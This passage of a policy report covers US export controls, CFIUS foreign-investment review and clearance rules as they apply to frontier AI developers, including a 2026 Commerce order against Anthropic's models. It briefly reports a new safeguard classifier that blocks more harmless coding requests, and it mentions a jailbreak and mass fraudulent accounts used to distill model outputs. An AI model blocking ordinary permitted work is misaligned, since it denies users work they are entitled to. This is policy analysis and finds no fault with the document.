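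In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, Legion argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted in the Export Control Reform Act and in emergency-powers legislation, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Anthropic did not join the suit.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether Commerce can treat remote use of a model as an export. The department could send a similar letter to another developer. An order that ends within three weeks is hard to challenge because a court may not reach the main question in time. The company also has a strong reason to obey the order before challenging it, since the penalties include prosecution.

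### Costs and effect on the risk

Everyone who used the two models immediately lost access to them. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks or Fable 5 for 18 days. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, lost access while it was evaluating them. This was an awkward result for a security measure, because the institute had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before release.

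The episode still affects Fable 5 users because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says it will try to correct this.

Some European lawmakers also called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European AI. Kahn thought the order could put investors off Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, and the AI critic Gary Marcus expected many Chinese-born researchers to go home.

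The government has published no evidence that a foreign military used either model or that the order prevented such use. Turning the models off stopped any misuse of them for 18 days, but the capability described in Amazon's report remained available throughout from other models, including a Chinese one.

The order probably sped up the new classifier. If Sacks is right that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak, Anthropic might not have built it without pressure. But the improvement was small if Anthropic's account of the government's tests is accurate. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

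Restricting Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations suited the suspected Chinese access better than requiring a licence for every foreign person. If the problem was a partner with Chinese ties, removing that partner would solve it. The licence requirement covers far more people and would still miss a Chinese agent who used an American's account. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China.

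### The proposal to bar foreign staff

Before June, administration officials had floated a wider ban that would have kept foreign employees of all American AI developers from using frontier models. Just Security attributes this to a report in the technology publication The Information, *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. According to the report, industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that Trump signed on June 2. The officials are unnamed and no draft is public, so it is unclear how far the proposal got or whether it would have exempted anyone.

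The June 12 letter applied much the same rule to one company, which alarmed the others. OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a Slack message reported by The Information. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on June 26, before it restored anyone's access to Fable 5. A national security memorandum that Trump had issued the week before the letter, NSPM-11, instead offers AI companies federal help with vetting their personnel.

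Others still want tighter rules. In October, Humans First, a conservative-led group that favours stronger guardrails on AI, published a platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

### The unpublished release framework

The June 2 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly rejects mandatory licensing. It gave officials 60 days, until August, to develop a classified process for deciding which models are covered.

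*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration had a framework by August but did not plan to publish it. The article described a voluntary system for cooperation before release that does not restrict open models once they are published. The framework's reach therefore depends on companies wanting the government's favor, and a source told Axios that this would not influence Chinese developers. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also found that many details remained confidential.

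On October 13, with the framework still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. Developers may take part voluntarily, but they have seen what Commerce did to Anthropic after the company declined a request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said the limited GPT-5.6 release "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

Conner lists questions that outsiders cannot answer without the text, including which models it covers, who has a copy, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Foreign employees of American AI companies also cannot check whether the text limits their access.

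## How well have deemed export controls kept know-how from spreading?

In fiscal year 2001, the Commerce Department approved 822 applications for deemed export licences and rejected three, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit of the system for Congress. An employer who applied to show listed technology to a foreign engineer could therefore expect approval. If the rule kept know-how from spreading, it mostly did so other than by refusing licences. Companies with licences may have limited what the engineer saw, and other companies may never have given a foreign employee the work.

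### Who received licences

Chinese citizens accounted for 73 percent of the 2001 approvals, or about 600 licences. Another 77 were for Russians, 19 for Iranians and 11 for Indians. Nearly half of the licences concerned electronics, a category that includes semiconductors, and almost all of those were for Chinese citizens. Commerce did not find this surprising, since citizens of close allies do not normally need a licence.

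One licence could once cover several people, and Commerce told GAO that some applications named ten or more. BIS now accepts only one person per application, so licence counts from different years are hard to compare. GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) instead counted people and compared the totals with approvals of H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreign workers temporarily. The table covers citizens of 13 countries of concern, and the visa figures include only engineering, computing and the physical and life sciences.

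| Fiscal year | People covered by deemed export licences | H-1B approvals | Licensed people per 1,000 H-1B approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 655 | 165,804 | 4.0 |
| 2005 | 375 | 156,969 | 2.4 |
| 2006 | 452 | 185,243 | 2.4 |
| 2007 | 556 | 204,095 | 2.7 |
| 2008 | 572 | 193,821 | 3.0 |
| 2009 | 568 | 142,758 | 4.0 |

Over the six years, the department licensed 3,178 people from these countries, while immigration officials approved about 1.05 million visas. The gap does not measure how many employers broke the rule. A programmer at a bank can hold an H-1B visa and never see listed technology, and much of the work in these fields needs no licence. GAO acknowledged this and recommended that Commerce find out how many of the visa holders should have had a licence, and Commerce agreed. Without that number, the table doesn't show whether evasion is widespread or the rule applies to very few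 jobs.

BIS's recent reports to Congress are less informative on this point. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives a total of about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, with no separate figure for deemed exports. BIS has compiled statistics on deemed exports alone, and its *Deemed Export Licensing Archive* lists editions going back to 2014.

UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (2023) quotes Senate testimony by Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary responsible for licensing, that the government denied or returned about 26 percent of China applications in 2022. That is far above the 2001 refusal rate, but her figure combines deemed exports with shipments of goods. It also includes returned applications, which are not refusals, since BIS may return one because the company left out information.

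CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that the approval rate depends on whether returned applications are counted. Across exports of every kind, BIS approved 85 percent of all applications in fiscal 2023, but 98 percent of those it either approved or denied. GAO's comparison of 822 approvals with three rejections leaves out returned applications, so it probably makes the system look more permissive than it was.

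### Whether employers applied when they should have

BIS has no direct way of knowing that a company has shared controlled technology with a foreign employee without a licence. In 2001 it looked for likely cases by screening about 54,000 visa applications for links between the applicant and foreign organisations of concern. Its analysts sent 160 cases to field offices but never learned what became of them, because the field offices had no system for reporting back. The screening also missed people who changed visa status while already in the United States, because Commerce did not receive their applications. GAO estimated that at least 15,000 people from countries of concern switched from student or other status to H-1B visas for scientific and technical jobs that year.

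By fiscal 2009, the department was screening only 150 visa applications a year, and it referred one. Officials told GAO that they now worked from leads and intelligence, which produced better investigations, and that reviewing the whole visa database would overwhelm a small staff with unfocused data. Their concern was reasonable, since even the old method turned up only three cases for every 1,000 applications. But they gave GAO no documents showing that investigations had improved, and nobody had recorded the results of the old method either.

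Some employers probably did not know the deemed export rule existed. GAO found in 2011 that Commerce still had no plan for informing small and medium-sized companies about it, although auditors had recommended one.

Even government bodies misread the rule. The National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, applied for 37 licences based on Commerce's advice about what counts as "use" of controlled equipment. Commerce processed the applications over 17 months before telling the agency that it did not need the licences. Auditors had asked Commerce to rewrite the definition of "use", but Commerce had only clarified it.

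### Whether companies kept to the conditions

Since Commerce rarely refused an application, it relied on conditions to limit the risk. In 2001, the standard conditions barred the foreign employee from using high-performance computers unsupervised, helping to design computers above a set performance limit, or seeing technical data on advanced microprocessors. The Defense Department, which reviews applications alongside Commerce, told GAO that without such conditions it would recommend rejecting many applications.

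Commerce staff rarely visited the companies and mostly confirmed that they had filed their security procedures, while officials at Defense and State assumed that Commerce was checking compliance. Commerce officials called compliance checks a low priority compared with work such as counterterrorism, and said the licensing system relies on firms being honest. They also argued that inspectors could not enforce some conditions however often they visited, because they could not tell whether a chip's features were smaller than the licence allowed, or know what an engineer had heard from colleagues over lunch.

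Commerce disputed GAO's conclusion that it had no effective monitoring, but conceded that nobody could fully monitor all the conditions and that the conditions needed to be more realistic. It started a monitoring programme in fiscal 2006 and ended it after fiscal 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. Commerce had not replaced the programme when GAO returned to the subject in 2011.

Conversations between colleagues are the most serious problem for the deemed export rule, because BIS justifies the rule by what people learn from working side by side. Limits on opening files are easier to enforce, since a company's servers can block access and keep a record. The rule is therefore likely to work better for code and documents than for the unwritten knowledge that engineers pick up from one another.

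Even licensed engineers may eventually go home. When reviewing applications, Commerce considered signs that the person meant to stay in the United States, such as having family there. Its officials said almost all of the licensed employees planned to stay, but had no data on how many had left.

### The chip exemption

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of technology for advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing, but exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirement. An American chip company could show technology covered by that requirement to a Chinese engineer in California without a licence, but needed one to send the same technology to Shanghai. BIS and the other agencies involved concluded that the security benefits of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that some Chinese employees would pass the technology on.

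The Commerce Department's inspector general accepted the decision but objected to the lack of any safeguard to go with it. According to the office's report, *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), it sent BIS an alert in October 2023 asking it to consider a plan for reducing the risk. BIS asked for public comments, received mostly support for the exemption, and declined to write a plan. The inspector general objected that the commenters had explained why companies should not need licences, and that BIS had not asked them whether it should do anything else to protect the technology.

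BIS relied on companies to protect their own technology, as it later did with gate-all-around transistors, but had no programme for checking whether their controls worked. In August 2024 it agreed to the recommendation to reduce the risk and proposed more outreach to the industry.

The same audit found no fault with ordinary licensing. The inspector general sampled 76 of the 17,801 approved applications for exports to China over five years and found that none had broken the regulations. This shows that the licensing officers followed their procedures, but not whether the technology stayed where the licences required.

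The exemption also makes the rule's record harder to judge. The October controls did not require a licence for any of the Chinese engineers who worked in American chip companies after 2022, so how much know-how leaked from those companies, if any, does not show how well the new deemed export requirement would have worked.

### The reform debate of 2004 to 2007

In March 2004 the Commerce inspector general published *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology*. Like GAO, the inspector general recommended a programme to check compliance with licence conditions. The inspector general also proposed judging people by their country of birth instead of their latest citizenship or permanent residency, but BIS dropped that proposal after objections.

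The proposal was aimed at a real gap, since BIS disregards the Iranian origins of the Canadian engineer in the earlier example, even if a foreign service could still pressure the engineer's relatives in Iran. But birthplace is a poor guide to such ties. Someone who left Iran as a baby would have needed a licence, while a Canadian-born engineer with close contacts in Tehran would not. The change would also have added licences to a system in which existing ones went unchecked.

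Commerce then set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which it told GAO would provide expert advice on the policy and its weaknesses. According to GAO's summary, the committee concluded in its 2007 report that deemed export controls can significantly strengthen national security by keeping advanced civilian technology from foreign militaries and terrorists. The committee also found that they can harm American industry and universities by imposing costs that foreign competitors do not face. Neither conclusion is an estimate of what the controls had actually done.

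### Penalties

Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, 16 deemed export investigations ended in penalties, an average of fewer than three a year. Commerce fined 14 companies about $2.3 million in total for giving people from 25 countries unauthorised access to controlled technology. The largest fine, $560,000, went to a company that had released technical data to one foreign employee or visitor without a licence. In the criminal cases, one company and two individuals were fined a total of $517,000 and lost their export privileges for 20 years for releasing listed technology to nationals of the same country as the recipient in the $560,000 case. GAO's public report does not name the companies or the country.

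Few, if any, recent penalties have been for deemed exports. BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025 and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties, but it describes none of the listed cases as a release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Most concern aircraft, guns and electronic parts sent abroad. Nearly nine-tenths of the money comes from one case, in which Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, agreed to a $95 million penalty for supplying a Chinese military university.

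Two of the year's criminal convictions come somewhat closer. Yuksel Senbol received 15 months in prison in a case in which technical data related to the US Air Force reached a foreign national. The charges were mainly fraud and money laundering, but they included a breach of arms export law. Liming Li received a year and a day for possessing stolen trade secrets, in a case that also involved exporting technology to China. Prosecutors who suspect an employee of taking know-how can use trade-secret law, which applies to people of any nationality, whether or not the technology is on a control list.

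There may be few penalties because companies are following the rule, because investigators are missing violations, or, for advanced chips, because the exemption left less to violate. Commerce also told GAO that prosecutors were reluctant to bring criminal cases over technical breaches of licence conditions. GAO treated the 2004 to 2009 penalties as a sign that technology was leaking, and they do prove that some foreign nationals gained unauthorised access. But they also show that investigators caught some of the companies responsible, and a larger number of penalties could have resulted from either more leaks or better detection.

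### Why the effect is hard to measure

GAO's *Export Controls* (2006), a review of research at universities, cites an American intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost" on the country. If the government cannot estimate the total loss, it cannot say how much larger the loss would have been without the deemed export rule. The government's counterintelligence chief told Congress in 2005 that it had limited insight into foreign intelligence operations in the United States. The official said that people other than known intelligence officers did much of the collecting, and that the government seldom knew when someone who came on legitimate business had another purpose.

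The rule's most useful effect may leave no record. If a company expects BIS to refuse a licence for a Chinese engineer and gives the job to someone else, BIS receives no application. BIS also receives no application if a company ignores the rule and shows its Chinese engineer everything. The licensing data therefore look the same whether the rule worked or failed. A low refusal rate is weak evidence that the rule does nothing, and a low number of applications is weak evidence that it works.

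Chip companies would have been somewhat cautious even without the deemed export rule, since they have commercial reasons to guard their designs. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to compare similar workplaces with and without it. The 2002 and 2011 GAO audits examined whether Commerce was running the system properly and did not attempt that comparison.

BIS may have accidentally made a comparison possible in September 2024, when it gave quantum companies a general licence for foreign staff but did not do the same for companies working on equipment that prints metal parts. Researchers could track how many people who leave each field join foreign competitors. However, the two fields differ in how much they rely on foreign staff, so any difference in the results might come from the industries rather than the rule.

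The hiring cut-off for gate-all-around transistors allows a closer comparison, because engineers hired shortly before and after September 6, 2024 would do similar work for the same companies. However, a company might stop hiring Chinese engineers for this work after that date, leaving few people in the second group. That would be evidence that the rule changes hiring, but it would not show whether the change kept any know-how in the country.

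BIS already collects some of the information such a study would need, because employers report to it on licensed engineers who leave. If BIS published totals, outsiders could at least see how many licensed engineers later joined companies in the countries the rule is meant to keep technology from.

The control lists limit what any such study could show about AI. According to GAO, the counterintelligence office also worried about commercial breakthroughs that the government had not yet added to the control list, because new technologies are hard to recognise early and easier to lose. AI training methods are not yet on the list, so even perfect enforcement of the deemed export rule would not stop an AI company from teaching them to a foreign employee.

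## How do rules on foreign ownership limit what investors can learn?

An investor with a board seat or a contractual right to information can learn how a company trains its models without working there. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can restrict deals that would give a foreign investor this kind of access. But CFIUS uses the export control lists to decide which technology is sensitive, so the lack of an enforced control on closed weights and training methods also leaves a gap in the rules on foreign investment.

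### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business in any industry. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the company or replacing its senior managers. It doesn't require a minimum ownership stake, so a shareholder with 20 percent and a veto over those decisions may have it.

Before 2018, a foreign investor who stayed short of control could take a board seat at a sensitive company without any review. Congress closed that gap with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put into effect. CFIUS can now also review a minority stake in a company that works with critical technologies, runs critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data, if the stake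 gives the investor at least one of three rights. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces the list:

- access to significant nonpublic technical information that the company holds
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone
- involvement in the company's substantive decisions, other than by voting shares

A board observer cannot vote but normally hears the same presentations as the directors, so an investor can learn almost as much from an observer's seat as from a director's. Once an investor has either seat, the size of its stake does not matter. CFIUS could review a 1 percent stake with an observer's seat but not a 9 percent stake with only an ordinary shareholder's vote. Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from review of their minority stakes, but CFIUS can still review their takeovers.

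### How a review runs

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Companies file anyway because CFIUS can examine a deal after it closes, and the president can order the investor to sell. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, the parties are normally safe from a second review.

The parties must file at least 30 days before closing in two situations. The first is when an investor largely owned by a foreign government takes 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive company. The second, under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the government's online text of the regulation, is when the company would need a licence to export its critical technology to the investor. Most licence exceptions don't affect this test, which also applies to the investor's own large shareholders. In one of the regulation's examples, exports to the buyer's country need no licence, but the parties must file because exports to the home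 country of a shareholder with 25 percent of the buyer do.

The parties to a deal can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days. If the agencies need more time, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which they can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide any case that CFIUS refers. In 2025, CFIUS received 140 declarations, 51 of them mandatory, and 207 notices.

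A difficult case can take much longer, because the parties may withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Parties did this with 25 percent of notices in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024 and 18 percent in 2023, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's summary, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). In most withdrawals, CFIUS had told the parties that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted time to consider CFIUS's terms. Government shutdowns also stopped the clock for more than 120 days in 2025.

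An AI developer that needs money quickly can avoid a CFIUS review by offering a foreign investor a minority stake without a board seat or technical access. This incentive is probably the most useful effect of the minority-stake rules, because the investor then has no right to the information CFIUS is meant to protect.

### Conditions in place of a veto

When CFIUS finds a risk, it looks for conditions that would reduce it before sending the deal to the president. In 2025 it set conditions for 25 notices, about 12 percent of the total, and cleared 15 of them after signing a mitigation agreement. Such an agreement can forbid the company to share trade secrets or technical information with the investor, limit communication between the two companies, and separate their computer networks. It can also require a government-approved director or security officer.

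CFIUS was monitoring 234 of these agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. In 2024, they made 79 visits and CFIUS issued five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. CFIUS issued no penalties in 2025, even where it found noncompliance, according to Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. It did formally find in two cases that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing. Fenwick, also a law firm, told clients not to assume that the risk of a penalty had fallen, because CFIUS can still impose fines.

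As with the conditions on deemed export licences, inspectors can check who has an account on a separate network more easily than they can check what a director tells the shareholder who nominated them.

### The gap for weights and training methods

For CFIUS, "critical technology" largely means technology that the government already controls for export. The definition includes military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, sensitive nuclear technology, and dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also includes items on the Commerce Control List that the United States restricts under multilateral agreements or for reasons of regional stability.

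BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* restricted closed weights on grounds of regional stability. If BIS had enforced it, the developer of a closed model above the rule's threshold would have counted as a critical technology company. The rule required a licence to export such weights to any country, so even a French fund taking an observer's seat on the developer's board would normally have had to file.

The Commerce Department has not formally removed the rule, so a cautious lawyer might argue that the weights are still listed and therefore still critical technology. But the duty to file depends on whether the company would need an export licence, and it would be hard to penalise an investor for ignoring a requirement that the government has said it will not enforce.

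A frontier developer may still count as sensitive for other reasons, such as designing its own chips with controlled technology. Many software companies also hold listed encryption technology, although filing is not mandatory if a particular licence exception covers it. A chatbot company probably holds health information on more than a million people, which is enough to make it a sensitive-data company. In any of these cases, CFIUS can review a foreign investor's board seat, even if the board mainly discusses language models.

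A right to technical briefings is less likely to trigger a review. The regulations define the relevant technical information as what someone needs to make a critical technology or to understand how critical infrastructure works. If a developer's models and methods are not critical technology, a contractual right to hear how it trains them does not bring a minority stake under review. Oddly, CFIUS can then review an investor with a board observer who may hear about training at a meeting, but not an investor whose contract promises regular briefings on it.

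The June 2026 order against Anthropic may have closed the gap for two models while it lasted. The order relied partly on section 4817 of the export control statute, and CFIUS treats emerging technologies controlled under that section as critical technologies. Since the order required a licence for every foreign person, a foreign investor taking a board seat would probably have had to file with CFIUS.

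That is an inference from the two texts, and CFIUS is not known to have taken this position. A court might also doubt that a letter sent to one company without public notice counts as a control under the definition. The question has been moot since the department lifted the order on June 30. Whether a filing is required also depends on the technology's status when the parties commit to the deal, so a new order would not require a filing from investors who had already signed.

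### A 3 percent stake in five forms

Suppose a Gulf government's fund wants to buy 3 percent of an American AI developer and is considering two. The first designs its own AI chips and would need a licence to send the designs to the fund's country. The second has only models and training methods that no enforced export control covers.

| How the fund invests | Developer with controlled chip designs | Developer with only uncontrolled models and methods |
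|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares and no special rights | No review | No review |
| Shares and an observer's seat | Review, with mandatory filing | Review only if the company is sensitive for another reason, such as personal data |
| Shares and briefings on the company's technology | Review, with mandatory filing, if the briefings cover the chips | No review |
| Passive partner in an American-run venture fund | No review | No review |
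| Partner in the same fund, which passes on technical information | Review, with mandatory filing, if the information concerns the chips | No review |

The fund's government ownership does not trigger a filing in any row, because 3 percent is below the 25 percent threshold. In a similar example in the regulation, a foreign company buys 4 percent of a critical technology manufacturer and gains the right to observe board meetings, which makes the stake subject to review. The parties in that example need not file, but only because of an industry test that the regulation no longer uses.

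A venture fund normally has a general partner, who chooses the investments, and limited partners, who supply most of the money. Under the rules in the eCFR, a foreign limited partner can sit on the fund's advisory committee without triggering review if the general partner is not a foreign person and the limited partner does not control the fund's decisions, choose or dismiss the general partner, or gain access to nonpublic technical information. The rules do not limit how much of the money comes from abroad, so a Gulf government could supply most of a fund's capital and still count as passive.

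A general partner who sits on the developer's board can still pass information to a passive limited partner by talking too freely. If the limited partner receives technical information about a critical technology, the regulation requires a filing for that partner's indirect stake, though not for the fund's own investment. But CFIUS would have to find out, and an informal conversation is harder to discover than a contract clause.

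### Deals that CFIUS stopped

CFIUS does not often need the president to block a deal. In 2025, the parties to seven notices abandoned their deals after CFIUS either found no conditions that would resolve its national security concerns or proposed conditions they would not accept. In two other cases, the president ordered the buyer to sell. The matching published orders concern Suirui, a Chinese company that had bought the video technology firm Jupiter Systems, and HieFo, which had bought a chip business from Emcore. President Trump ordered HieFo to sell because a Chinese citizen controlled it.

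Suirui had owned Jupiter since 2020 and HieFo had owned the Emcore business since 2024, so both had time to learn what they could from their purchases before the orders came. A forced sale does not remove what the buyer has learned. In 2011 the Chinese company Huawei agreed to give up patents it had bought from 3Leaf, a failed Californian server company, after CFIUS objected. But Huawei had also hired some of 3Leaf's engineers, and giving up the patents could not undo anything they might already have told their new colleagues.

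Blocking a deal early works better. In 2017 Trump stopped a fund backed by the Chinese state from buying Lattice Semiconductor, so the buyer never gained an owner's access. CFIUS reviews have also affected Gulf investors in AI chips. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that CFIUS had pressed a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco to sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up. The AI chipmaker Cerebras and its Emirati investor G42 changed their deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it. None of these deals involved a developer of frontier models.

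CFIUS also searches for deals that nobody reported. In 2025 it identified thousands of candidates, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. The figures suggest that most candidates raised no obvious problem, but they cannot show how many risky minority stakes CFIUS missed. Companies need not disclose who received a board observer's seat in a private funding round.

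The rules may deter foreign investors from sensitive companies, but filing figures are a poor measure of this. Total filings rose from 325 in 2024 to 347 in 2025. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives an earlier peak of 440, and Fenwick attributes the fall since 2022 to broader trends in deal activity. Wiley also notes that Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025 but did not account for the most separate deals. Repeat filings therefore make Chinese investment look larger than it was.

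Godsell, Lel and Miller (2023), in *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization*, compared industries before and after Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2007 and found that foreign takeovers fell in the industries most exposed to review. This is better evidence of deterrence than filing counts because the study used unaffected industries as a comparison. But it does not show whether review deters investors from taking minority stakes without control, which the study did not measure and the 2007 law did not cover. It also does not show how many of the lost takeovers would have posed a security risk.

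### Gulf money in frontier developers

Frontier developers need more capital than most investors can supply, and the Gulf's sovereign funds have plenty. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, took part in funding rounds for OpenAI and xAI in 2024. Qatar's sovereign fund invested in xAI and, in September 2025, in Anthropic. In 2024, a company linked to Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, bought Anthropic shares from the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

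The reported terms suggest that some of these stakes were passive. CNBC reported that the shares FTX sold carried no voting rights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a July 2025 message obtained by Wired that the company would seek purely financial investment from the Gulf. He acknowledged that the prospect of more money in later rounds could still give the investors some soft power. CFIUS cannot regulate that kind of influence when the investor holds no special rights.

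Public figures are of little use for tracking Gulf investment in AI developers. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, second only to China's 87 in CFIUS's published table. Saudi investors filed 10 and Qatari investors five. In 2025, eight filings from Emirati investors concerned critical technology companies, the same number as from China. But CFIUS does not name the companies, and a passive stake in an AI developer would not require a filing.

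Each year, CFIUS also studies investment from countries that boycott Israel. Its 2025 edition found 13 deals by investors from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar, with a known value of $58.5 billion. The study does not cover the United Arab Emirates, and it excludes stakes below 50 percent that appear only in a commercial database, so it would miss most of the minority investments described above.

A stock-market listing gives a developer more sources of money, but it also lets almost anyone buy a small passive stake. Anthropic expected to retain about $117 billion from its November 2026 listing and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Ordinary public shareholders get the same financial disclosures as everyone else, which contain little about how to train a model. They also have less voting power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects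 the founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

Some of the buyers had closer ties to Anthropic than their shares suggest. Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom about $1 billion, and Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment. CFIUS has no role in either purchase because both companies are American. It also could not review an ordinary supply contract with a foreign company, even though the supplier could learn a lot from the contract without owning any shares.

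### Companies that do classified work

A company that wants classified contracts must also disclose foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) before the government clears its facilities. It must report any foreign holding of 5 percent or more, foreign directors, and significant foreign debt or income. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees most cleared contractors, then decides what arrangement would keep the foreign investor away from classified work.

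The hypothetical Gulf fund's 3 percent stake would fall below the reporting threshold for shares. If the fund raised its stake to 8 percent without gaining the right to appoint a director, the company's board might only need to pass a resolution stating that the fund would have no access to classified information and no influence over classified contracts. If the fund could appoint a director but did not control the company, the company would normally need a security control agreement, which adds American directors with security clearances and a committee to oversee security.

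Stronger measures apply when a foreign owner has effective control of a company. Under a special security agreement, the owner can have representatives on the board, but outside directors with security clearances must outnumber them. The company may need special approval to see the most sensitive information, such as top secret material. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its voting rights to government-approved US citizens with security clearances, who run the business. The owner keeps a say over only a few major decisions, such as selling the company. A voting trust works in much the same way, but the owner also transfers legal title to the shares.

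These arrangements go further than most CFIUS conditions because the foreign owner can lose nearly all its influence. The two systems also overlap, since a foreign investor does not have to make the CFIUS filing for critical technology if it holds its stake only through a company with a valid clearance and one of the four agreements.

Rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) protect classified work and export-controlled information. They do not cover a commercial model just because its developer also has a defence contract. A developer could put its classified work in a subsidiary with its own board and cleared staff, and the strictest FOCI conditions might then not apply to the laboratory that trains its commercial models. The government could extend those conditions to the laboratory by classifying the model weights, but then only cleared staff could work with the weights.

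### American investment abroad

American investors can bring knowledge as well as money to a rival country. A venture firm that backs a Chinese AI start-up may help it hire, introduce it to customers and advise its managers. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) refers to such "intangible benefits" in explaining rules that took effect on January 2, 2025. The rules cover American investment in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI.

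The rules ban some deals and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. For AI, which rule applies depends partly on how much computation the Chinese company uses in training. Americans may not invest in a company developing a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and must report an investment if the figure is above 10^23. They also may not invest in a company developing a system for military use or mass surveillance, however much computation it uses.

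The Treasury had received about 100 notifications by October 2026, roughly 21 months after the rules took effect. This count doesn't show how many deals the rules stopped, because an investor who drops a prohibited deal has nothing to report. Officials have also examined deals after they were made. In 2025, the Treasury asked the American venture firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders. The Chinese government reviewed Manus's later sale to Meta.

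Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The law adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025). According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, the law also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the countries of concern, and creates a process for finding deals that investors did not report. The existing rules apply until the Treasury finishes the new ones, which are due around March 2027.

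The Treasury published its draft rule in October 2026 and is accepting comments until December 7. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule would also restrict biotechnology deals. It would not cover the main ways Chinese companies could learn about American models directly, such as hiring researchers or using the models as customers. Its effect on funding may also be limited. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese state policy and capital support the country's open-weight developers, which reduces their need for American investors.

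### When the developer checks who owns the customer

Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the company already refused service in places such as China. In September 2025 it changed its terms to also refuse any company, anywhere in the world, that is majority-owned by entities headquartered in those places. Chhabra said no other frontier developer had gone as far.

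Before the change, a Chinese group could have avoided a geographic ban by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, opening an account there and using the model for the parent's work. The rule now excludes such a subsidiary even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore. It is also more precise than the June 2026 order, which covered every foreign person, because a French company with French owners can remain a customer.

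A customer can hide its owners by signing up through a reseller or a front company, and some countries do not publish who owns the companies they register. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers for distillation. An ownership test cannot exclude someone who lies about who they are, so the developer also has to look for suspicious patterns of use.

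The 50 percent threshold misclassifies some companies. As worded, the rule would exclude Volvo Cars, a Swedish carmaker majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely, but accept an American start-up in which a Chinese technology company held 40 percent and a board seat. It might also accept a Singapore start-up whose Chinese founders held the shares personally, because the rule applies only to owners that have a headquarters.

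## What do security clearances and staff vetting catch, and what do they miss?

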